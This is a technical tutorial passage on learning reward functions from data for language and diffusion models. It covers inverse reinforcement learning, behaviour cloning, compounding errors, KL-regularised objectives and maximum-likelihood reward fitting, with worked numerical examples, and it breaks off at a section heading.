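# Learning reward functions from text, images and other data

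## Background: generating text and images as decisions without a stated reward

A reward function assigns a number to an output, or to each step of producing it, where higher means better. For most of what generative models produce, nobody can write down a good reward function. People find it easier to provide examples of what they want, such as an expert's answer, a real photograph, or a molecule with the right properties. Reward learning means inferring a reward function from these examples, or from other evidence of what people want, and then using it to train or judge a model. The idea and most of its vocabulary come from robotics and control, where it is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

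### Policies, rewards and the inverse problem

Control researchers describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, an agent chooses an action, and a transition rule, which may involve chance, determines the next state. A reward function scores the step. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy on the results of its own actions to maximize the total reward.

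All of this assumes a reward, and rewards are awkward to write. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might award +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, and −1 for any action that takes it further away. This reward leaves out how much room to keep in front and behind, and every term the designer adds needs a weight relative to the others. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with recordings of drivers merging and looks for a reward function under which their behaviour would be good or likely.

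*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for doing this. One of its test problems was a grid of 25 squares. In Shaz-5's public re-implementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, the agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one, which is the only square with a reward. The agent can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The algorithm receives the movement rule and the expert's policy, meaning the direction the expert takes from each square, and has to work out where the reward is.

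Label the expert's choice in every square $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of probabilities of getting from one square to another under action $a$, let $R$ be the list of rewards for the squares, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0 .$$

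The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the long-run value of each square to someone who follows the expert. The inequality therefore requires that no alternative move leads, on average, to a better square than the expert's move. Because the inequality is linear in $R$, we can search for $R$ with standard linear programming.

Too many rewards fit the expert's behavior. A reward of zero everywhere always fits because it makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* points out. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred a reward that separates the expert's action from the next best by a wide margin and that is small and non-zero in only a few squares. This rule picks a sensible reward on the grid, but the ambiguity has remained a problem in the field.

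Ng and Russell argued for inferring a reward rather than copying the expert's moves because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If a wall is added across the grid, the expert's moves no longer work near it, but the reward on the goal square is still correct.

### Text as a decision process

Text generation fits easily into the same framework. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a two-step example. The initial state is the prompt "The color of the sky". The language model, which is the policy, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and outputs "is". The transition appends this token, so the new state is "The color of the sky is". The next action, "blue", completes the sentence. Generation stops when the model outputs an end marker or reaches a length limit.

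Every component now has a counterpart except the reward. Appending tokens does not reveal whether "blue" was a good choice. Sun and van der Schaar therefore describe text generation as a decision process whose reward is missing and must be filled in from data. They argue that this applies even to mathematics and programming, where a verifier (a program or rule that checks answers) can score the final result, because no oracle supplies the correct answer to an arbitrary question and somebody has to build the check from data. There is no such verifier for the helpfulness of a reply or the quality of a summary.

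One can also treat the whole answer as a single action, so the process has one step and the reward is assigned to the prompt and answer together. The choice matters mainly when a method needs to assign credit or blame to particular tokens.

### Images as a decision process

A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action. Let $c$ be the prompt, $x_T$ the initial noise and $x_0$ the finished image. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, $(c,t,x_t)$. The action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, which the model draws from its distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$. That image then becomes the current one, and the step number drops by one. The reward is zero until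 the end, when a function $r(x_0,c)$ scores the finished image.

Cutting the process into steps has a practical point. To compute the probability of a finished image one would have to sum over every path of noisy images that could lead to it, which is intractable. A single denoising step, by contrast, is a Gaussian distribution with a density that anyone can write down. RL can then use the gradient

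$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big],$$

which changes the probability of every step in a chain according to the score of the image at its end. In the experiments of Black and colleagues this worked better than treating the finished image as one action and retraining the model on its own samples, weighted by reward. The formulation has stuck: *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) adopts it symbol for symbol.

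Black and colleagues used the size of the compressed image file as one reward and the score from an existing model of aesthetic quality, trained on 176,000 human ratings, as another. They did not infer their rewards from demonstrations. When generation is treated as a series of decisions, any scoring function can serve as the reward.

| | Grid world | Language model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
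| State | The agent's square | The text so far | Prompt, step number and noisy image |
| Action | One of four directions | The next token | The next, slightly cleaner image |
| Transition | A move, with some chance of going astray | Append the token | Replace the old image with the new one |
| Reward | On the goal square | Missing | Missing |

### Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning

With demonstrations but no reward, the simplest course is to imitate. In control the method is called behaviour cloning, and it goes back at least to ALVINN, Pomerleau's self-driving system of 1988. The designer collects pairs of a state $s$ and the expert's action $a$, and trains the policy to make those actions probable:

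$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes an already trained language model and makes a set of demonstrations as probable as possible under it. The log-probability of an answer $y$ with $H$ tokens to a prompt $x$ splits into a sum over tokens:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi(y_h\mid x,y_{<h}).$$

Each term is the log-probability of an action (the token $y_h$) in a state (the prompt and the tokens before it). Maximising the sum over the demonstrations is behaviour cloning, up to a constant factor. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that pretraining is also behaviour cloning, so language models learn mostly by imitation.

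Ordinary training of a diffusion model is also imitation. Training adds noise to a real image step by step, and the model learns to copy the steps in reverse, from noise back to the image. This approximately maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of real images.

### Compounding errors

A cloned policy is trained only on states the expert visited, but in use it has to act in whatever states its own actions produce. If a car driven by such a policy drifts slightly towards the verge, it reaches a position absent from the expert's recorded driving, and its next action is likely to be worse.

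Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the expert's states, and each mistake adds at most 1 to the total cost, then over $T$ steps its cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. The bound grows with the square of $T$ because one early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the worst case is ten extra mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. In some problems the cost does grow as $T^2\epsilon$.

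Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy visited, adds these pairs to the data, and retrains. If an expert could recover quickly from any single wrong action, the extra loss grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), DAgger remains a standard method in robotics, alongside the cruder method of carrying out several actions each time the robot consults its policy, which leaves fewer occasions to go wrong.

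Text generation has the same problem, which Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The model learns to continue human-written prefixes but must then continue its own. DAgger is hard to apply here because someone would have to supply the right next word after every flawed partial sentence. A less laborious substitute feeds the model some of its own words while keeping the original sentence as the target, but this can train the model on the wrong word. In the paper's example, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", so the next training target is "walk" again. Ranzato and colleagues instead used RL, sampling whole sentences from the model and rewarding them with BLEU, a formula that counts overlapping word sequences between a translation and a human reference.

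In practice, errors may compound less than the $T^2$ bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behaviour cloning with the log-probability objective above need not get worse as episodes lengthen. This holds if the total reward for an episode stays within a fixed range, the family of policies does not become more complex with episode length, and the family contains the expert's policy. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between the cloned policy and the expert did not grow with the length of the task. Their simpler experiments on language generation gave similar but less clear results.

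The last condition is the one most likely to fail for language models. A network of limited size cannot exactly represent the distribution of all text on the internet, and a small model cannot exactly represent a stronger one whose answers it copies. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that even when the best model in the family is within a squared distance of $\epsilon^2$ of the source, next-token training can return one whose squared distance is of order $\epsilon^2H$, up to the maximum possible distance. They also proved that no objective that adds up per-token losses can avoid a factor proportional to $H$ in general. The old worry that error grows with length therefore still applies, but the cause is now the model's inability to represent what it imitates.

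Even if a model's error rate per step stays constant, it is less likely to complete a longer task without a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently, its chance of a flawless run falls below one half after 69 steps; at 0.999, this takes 693 steps. In the stricter sense, compounding means that the error rate per step itself rises. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested for this directly with a task that needs no planning, in which the model looks up the number attached to a word in a supplied dictionary and adds it to a running total. They altered the conversation history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more errors they inserted, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. "Thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before answering,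 were largely unaffected.

That last finding fits the diagnosis, since many such models have been through RL on their own outputs, but the experiment does not separate the effects of that training from those of reasoning step by step. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter stays correct where the running sum fails. The counter only goes up by one, and the model writes it down and reads it back each time.

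RL trains a model on states the model itself reaches, without an expert to correct each action. It requires only a score for what the model produced, and an inferred reward can supply that score when nobody has a formula for it.

### How generation differs from control

Transitions in text and diffusion are deterministic and known in advance. With a helicopter, the designer may first have to learn how it responds to the controls, and random exploration will crash it. A bad sample of text or an image only wastes some computing time. One of the original reasons for wanting a reward was that it could still be used after the transitions changed, for example when a wall was added to a grid. This reason is weaker for text, because the rules for appending tokens never change. A reward for text still has to work on new prompts, and when the policy moves away from the outputs on which the reward was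 learned.

Sun and van der Schaar put the number of available actions at around ten in Atari games, a hundred in board games and a million for a language model. StarCraft has more, at $10^{26}$ per move, so a language model's action count is not unusual. The larger obstacle is the number of complete outputs. Ranzato and colleagues calculated in 2015 that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ possible sentences of ten words and $10^{120}$ of thirty. No algorithm can list these states in a matrix as Ng and Russell did with 25 squares, and a policy that starts from random words will almost never produce a good sentence. The reward and the policy therefore both have to be neural networks or something similarly compact, and RL has to start from a model that already writes well. For diffusion models, the actions are continuous, and each one is an entire noisy image.

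The third difference is that text and image tasks usually have no true reward against which to test an inferred one. When researchers test IRL on a control problem, they usually know the true reward, because they or the makers of the simulator wrote it. They hide it from the algorithm, then use it to score the result. Arora and Doshi recommend using the true reward to compare the expert's policy with the policy that comes from the inferred reward, and they note that this measure is useless without a true reward. For a summary, a conversation or a photograph, researchers usually have to use human ratings, benchmark scores or the quality of the model that the inferred reward helped to train, each of which tests something slightly different. Tasks with a verifier are the main exception, which makes them valuable for testing.

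### Staying close to a reference model

An inferred reward is most trustworthy for outputs like those from which it was learned. A policy that maximises it without restraint may find strange outputs that score well by mistake. RL for generative models therefore commonly adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the model from before RL began. The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference:

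$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $r$ is the reward, whether someone wrote it or a method inferred it. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs is from the reference model's:

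$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. Because it averages over the policy's own outputs, the penalty is heavy when the policy favours something the reference model considers very unlikely, and mild when the policy merely stops producing some of what the reference model would have produced. Suppose the policy puts all its probability on one answer to which the reference model gives probability 1/8. The divergence is then $\log 8$, about 2.08. With $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.21 units of reward, so the change from the reference model improves the objective only if the answer's reward exceeds the reference model's average by more than that. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, and $\beta=0$ removes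 the penalty.

Variants are common. Wulfmeier and colleagues use an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions and amounts to using a uniform distribution as the reference. Black and colleagues leave the penalty out of their objective and limit the size of each update instead. Fan and colleagues study the KL penalty for diffusion models with DPOK, a method that appeared at the same time.

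The penalty also changes the inverse problem. On Ng and Russell's grid, a reward of zero everywhere was compatible with any behaviour. Under the regularised objective with $\beta$ above zero, a reward of zero makes the reference model the best policy, so a zero reward is no longer compatible with an expert who writes differently. The task is now to find a reward whose best policy, allowing for the penalty, would produce outputs like the demonstrations. That policy has a closed form, so the reward can be fitted by maximum likelihood.

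## Fitting a reward function by maximum likelihood

### The best policy for a given reward

Fix a prompt $x$ and a reward $r$. Multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by an exponential of that answer's reward, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

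The rescaling number $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant. Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this for the reward in the regularised objective makes the reference probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

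The policy $\pi$ now appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi_r$ is the single best policy for the reward $r$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the result from the same fact, without calculus. Control theorists published versions of the formula in 2005 and 2007, and according to Dymetman, language-model researchers later rediscovered it largely on their own.

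Under this formula, if one answer's reward exceeds another's by $\beta\log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$, the policy's odds of producing the first answer rather than the second are double the reference model's. An answer that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Experts give them in shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\beta=1$ and rewards of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its answer's reward gives 0.611, 0.271 and 0.181. These add up to $Z=1.063$, and dividing by $Z$ gives the policy's probabilities, 0.574, 0.255 and 0.170.

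### Expert answers minus the policy's answers

We can now fit the reward by choosing its parameters $\theta$ so that the best policy for it makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. Write $\pi_\theta$ for that policy and $\mathcal{D}$ for the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}r_\theta(x,y)-\log Z_\theta(x)\Big].$$

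The reference term does not depend on $\theta$, and the reward term is easy to differentiate. The normalising constant looks harder, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Its logarithm, however, has a convenient derivative:

$$\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{Z_\theta(x)}\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\,\frac{\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

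The fraction in front of each reward gradient is exactly the policy's probability for that answer, so the sum is an average over the policy's own outputs. The full gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) carries out this derivation for language models. Each step raises the reward for text that experts write and lowers it for text that the current policy generates. When the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero and the fitting stops.

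In the three-answer example, let the reward be a table with one free number per answer, all starting at zero. The policy starts as the reference model, so the first gradient is the data shares minus the reference probabilities, $(0.2,-0.1,-0.1)$. A step of size 1 produces the rewards used above and moves the policy to (0.574, 0.255, 0.170), where the gradient is smaller, $(0.126,-0.055,-0.070)$. The step raises the average log-likelihood from −0.887 to −0.838. The maximum is −0.802.

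The policy reaches that maximum when its probabilities equal the data shares. Each reward is then the logarithm of the data share divided by the reference probability, which gives $\log(0.7/0.5)=0.34$, $\log(0.2/0.3)=-0.41$ and $\log(0.1/0.2)=-0.69$. Adding the same constant to all three changes $Z$ but not the policy, so the fit determines the rewards only up to a constant. Answer B gets a lower reward than A partly because experts choose it less often, but also because the reference model produces it more often than the experts do. A fitted reward measures how far the experts depart from the reference model, so a different reference model would give different rewards from the same data. The scale of the rewards also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ they would be a tenth as large and the policy would be the same.

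We could compute $Z$ directly for three answers, but not for the $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences. We can still estimate the gradient by sampling from a policy. Suppose ten expert answers contain seven As, two Bs and one C, and ten policy answers contain five As, three Bs and two Cs. Subtracting the policy counts from the expert counts and dividing by ten gives the first gradient again. The counts in real batches would vary around these values, and more samples would reduce the noise.

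If the reward is a table with a free entry for every answer, the fitted policy reproduces each answer's share of the data, which maximum-likelihood training would have done directly. Any gain from learning a reward first therefore has to come from restrictions on the reward or the policy, or from how training proceeds. Li and colleagues give an example with three answers, a uniform reference model and a single demonstration. SFT puts all its probability on the demonstrated answer. If the reward has to lie between 0 and $\beta$, the best policy gives that answer a probability of 0.58 and the other two 0.21 each. They count this as an advantage of IRL, but the difference comes entirely from the cap on the reward. Without the cap, the demonstrated answer's reward would grow indefinitely and the policy would approach the SFT solution.

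### Maximum-entropy IRL

Control researchers derived the same gradient in a different way. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled how taxi drivers choose routes. They described each route by a list of features $f$, such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns, and assumed that its reward was a weighted sum $\theta^\top f$. They started from the condition that the model's routes have, on average, the same features as the drivers' routes. A model that meets this condition earns the same average reward as the drivers, whatever the true weights are.

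Many distributions over routes meet the condition. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the condition allows and so adds no preferences of its own. For a road network, where each turn has a certain outcome, this distribution is

$$P(\text{route})=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\text{route})}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

This is the policy $\pi_r$ with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference. The weights that satisfy the matching condition also maximise the likelihood of the drivers' routes, and the gradient is the drivers' average features minus the model's. When the reference is not uniform, the corresponding result from Dymetman's identities is that, among all distributions with the required average features, the fitted one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

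When the reward has no feature that distinguishes two answers, the fitted policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them. In the three-answer example, if the reward has a single weight that applies only to answer A, maximum likelihood sets that weight to 0.85. The policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12. A's probability matches the data, but B and C split the remainder in the reference model's ratio of 3 to 2, although the experts' ratio was 2 to 1.

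Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles and a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They fitted weights for 22 features on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The most probable route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. An earlier kind of IRL model, which assigns probabilities turn by turn, reached 77.3%, so the improvement over it was small, though statistically significant.

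The turn-by-turn model is flawed because it can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first road. If the model scores each first road by the best route beyond it, the two roads score the same and each gets a probability of 50%. The two routes that share a road then get 25% each, while the third gets 50%. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. A step-by-step policy can reproduce this if it scores each road by its soft value, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the rewards of all the routes beyond it. The shared road's soft value is then $\log 2$ higher than the other's, which gives it odds of 2 to 1. A policy that picks tokens one at a time needs soft values for the same reason.

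An algorithm can compute soft values exactly on a road network. Many routes share segments, so one backward pass over the segments replaces a sum over all routes. A backward pass saves no computation on text, because two different openings never lead to the same state. Ziebart and colleagues' formula is still exact for text, because it needs an approximation only when transitions are random, and text transitions are not.

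### Two levels and a single loop

Without an exact sum, the method needs samples from the best policy for the current reward, and the way to get such a policy is to train it with RL. The whole problem therefore has two levels:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

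The outer level fits the reward to the data, and the inner level trains the policy on the reward. Two-level problems usually require expensive second derivatives, to track how the inner solution shifts when the outer variable changes. Li and colleagues show that this one does not. Since $\beta\log Z$ is the highest value the inner objective can reach, the problem is equivalent to

$$\max_\theta\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big],$$

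where $y$ is an expert's answer and $\tilde y$ is the policy's. Updates to the reward widen the gap between the two scores, and updates to the policy narrow it.

A direct implementation would still run RL to completion before every change to the reward. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, avoid this with a single loop, designed for control problems with an entropy bonus instead of a reference model. Each iteration does the following:

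1. Compute the soft value of each action for the current policy under the current reward.
2. Improve the policy once, by making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its soft value.
3. Take one expert trajectory and generate one from the new policy.
4. Move the reward parameters along the expert's reward gradient minus the policy's.

The policy is never fully trained for the current reward, so its samples come from slightly the wrong distribution. The method still works because the policy converges quickly while the reward changes slowly. Zeng and colleagues proved that with a reward step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, two quantities averaged over $K$ iterations shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt K$: the largest gap in log-probability between the current policy and the best policy for the current reward, and the squared length of the likelihood gradient. Halving the bound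 on either average therefore takes four times as many iterations.

The proof assumes that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with the parameters. It also assumes that, under any policy, the system can get from any state to any other and the influence of its starting state shrinks at a geometric rate. A walking robot may roughly satisfy this second condition, but a text that only grows longer does not, unless we count starting a new prompt as a step. The analysis uses exact soft values, whereas the experiments estimate them with neural networks.

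Even when all the assumptions hold, the algorithm is only guaranteed to approach a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best reward. But Zeng and colleagues proved that when rewards are linear in fixed features, the two-level problem is the dual of maximum-entropy IRL and has no inferior stationary points. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) provides guarantees for a single-loop algorithm with neural-network rewards if the network is wide enough.

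In experiments on five simulated robots, the algorithm received one recorded expert run per task. The better of its two versions scored between 84% and 101% of the expert's score. Behaviour cloning scored 13% on one robot and under 2% on the other four. This comparison favours IRL because it could also train in the simulator, while behaviour cloning had only the recording.

Zeng and colleagues also learned a reward on one four-legged robot and used it to train another with different dynamics. The reward transferred largely but not fully, as the second robot's policy scored 188, compared with 320 when trained on the true reward and 156 for the best rival IRL method.

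If a language model's whole answer counts as one action, its soft value is its reward, and a single policy improvement would give $\pi_r$ exactly. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so researchers approximate it with a limited amount of RL. Li and colleagues found it too slow to switch frequently between training the reward and training the policy, and in their experiments with a separate reward model they trained the reward once over the whole dataset and then the policy once.

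That shortcut departs from maximum likelihood. If the policy's samples all come from the starting model, the gradient in the three-answer example stays at $(0.2,-0.1,-0.1)$ and the rewards grow until someone stops the training. Li and colleagues' convergence bound contains a term that shrinks only as the number of policy updates rises. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) alternates between reward and policy updates for several rounds, but it replaces the exact gradient with a loss that trains the reward model to tell expert answers from model answers.

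### Learning the reward that makes RL match the data

Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, apply the two-level idea to maximum-likelihood training in general, motivated by generative models of text and images. Maximum-likelihood training scores a language model's output one token at a time, while users and benchmarks judge whole outputs. Recent studies they cite also found that models forget less of what they knew after RL fine-tuning than after SFT. They therefore ask whether one can learn a reward from a dataset so that RL with that reward trains a better model than maximum likelihood does.

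Their reward $r(\hat y,y)$ compares a generated output $\hat y$ with the true output $y$ for the same input. The inner level trains a model $p$ to maximise the expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the model's entropy. The outer level chooses the reward so that the trained model assigns the highest likelihood to the real data. This reward requires the true output, so it can be used in training but cannot score an answer to a new question. The reward $r(x,y)$ in the earlier derivation requires only the prompt and the answer.

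Benechehab and colleagues solve the problem exactly under two assumptions. The data and the model both follow Gaussian distributions whose means are linear in the input and whose covariances are fixed, and the reward is a negative weighted squared distance:

$$r_U(\hat y,y)=-(\hat y-y)^\top U(\hat y-y).$$

The only unknown in the reward is the matrix $U$, and the unique best choice is $U^*=\frac{\lambda}{2}\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise in the data.

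The exponential form of the best policy explains why. Suppose each output is a single number, distributed with variance 4 around a mean $m$ that depends on the input. Averaged over the data, the reward for an output $\hat y$ is $-u(\hat y-m)^2$ plus a constant. The best policy is proportional to $e^{-u(\hat y-m)^2/\lambda}$, which is a Gaussian with variance $\lambda/(2u)$. To match the data, this variance must be 4, so $u=\lambda/8$. Noisier data would require a smaller $u$, which penalizes errors less. With $\lambda=1$ and plain squared distance ($u=1$), the model's variance would be 0.5, making its predictions far too confident.

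Given $U^*$, the inner level minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $q$ is the true distribution. The proof of this result depends on the Gaussian assumptions. Ordinary maximum likelihood minimises the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Both have the same solution if the model can represent the data exactly. Otherwise, maximum likelihood tends to spread the model over everything in the data, while minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ tends to concentrate it on the most common outputs.

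Benechehab and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data, using a neural network as the model. RL with the theoretically best reward followed almost the same likelihood curve as direct maximum-likelihood training, and it matched the mean and variance of the data sooner. With plain squared distance, the predicted variance shrank to zero for some values of $\lambda$ and training became unstable. The reward in this test had a single adjustable number, so learning it meant setting the balance between reward and entropy.

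For real data, where $\Sigma$ is unknown, they propose two algorithms. The heuristic one estimates a covariance matrix from the training outputs, inserts it into the formula for $U^*$, and trains the model by RL. This estimate measures the spread of all outputs, but the theorem requires the spread that remains once the input is known. When inputs explain much of the variation, the estimate overstates the noise and makes the reward too lenient.

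The more general version learns the reward parameters $\phi$ by gradient descent on the outer objective. For this it needs to know how the trained model's parameters $\theta^*$ shift when $\phi$ changes. At the end of inner training the gradient of the inner objective $L_{\mathrm{in}}$ is zero, and it has to stay zero as $\phi$ moves. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 L_{\mathrm{in}}}{\partial\theta^2}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}+\frac{\partial^2 L_{\mathrm{in}}}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}=0,$$

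a system of linear equations for the unknown shift $d\theta^*/d\phi$. This technique, implicit differentiation, saves storing every step of the inner training, but it assumes that the inner training has converged. On the synthetic data, 100 outer steps with 50 inner steps each brought the reward parameter from 1 to near its theoretical value.

Benechehab and colleagues tried the heuristic version on two public classification datasets with logistic regression. On credit defaults, its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 79.8% for maximum likelihood and 75.5% for RL with plain squared distance. On poker hands, the corresponding figures were 52.4%, 48.6% and 38.2%. Accuracy can mislead on the credit data because most customers do not default. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks defaulters above other customers, rose only from 70.5% to 71.3%. The theorem does not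 cover these tests because class labels are not Gaussian, and they do not report the likelihood that the outer level is meant to maximise.

They do report it for model-based reinforcement learning, where a network learns to predict a system's next state from its current state and action. The data came from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, controlled by three policies of differing skill. Each cell lists the results for the simple, medium and expert datasets, and lower values are better in every column.

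| Training method | Mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4.25 / 4.59 / 5.39 | 0.47 / 0.73 / 0.49 |
| RL, plain squared distance | 1.99 / 2.41 / 1.74 | 5.28 / 7.96 / 4.20 |
| RL, heuristic reward | 2.30 / 2.74 / 1.98 | 2.67 / 2.86 / 2.90 |
| RL, reward from implicit differentiation | 1.90 / 2.31 / 1.76 | 2.08 / 2.32 / 2.08 |

Maximum likelihood training achieves clearly the highest likelihood. This is almost guaranteed on the training data, since the outer level can choose only among models that direct training could also have found. Training with the learned rewards recovers much of the likelihood lost by training with plain squared distance. The learned rewards contribute little to the reduction in squared error, because plain squared distance already achieves nearly all of it and has slightly lower error on the expert data. The experiments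 leave open whether a controller that plans with these predictions would perform better.

These results give little support to the motivation from text and vision, because none of the experiments generates text or images. Each task is a single prediction, so the experiments cannot test whether a reward for whole outputs helps with long sequences. They also cannot test forgetting, because none of them fine-tunes a pretrained model. Benechehab and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is restrictive and list language-model fine-tuning and machine translation as future work. Squared distance is a sensible measure for a robot's next position, but two good summaries of the same article may share few words, so a version for text would need a distance that treats them as close.

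## Adding a value function to next-token training

The two-level methods need a policy that keeps generating text. Inverse soft Q-learning doesn't need a separate reward network, and its offline form doesn't need generated text either. It learns how good each state is, and both the policy and the reward can be calculated from those values. In a language model, this amounts to ordinary next-token training with one extra term in the loss.

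### Reading logits as values

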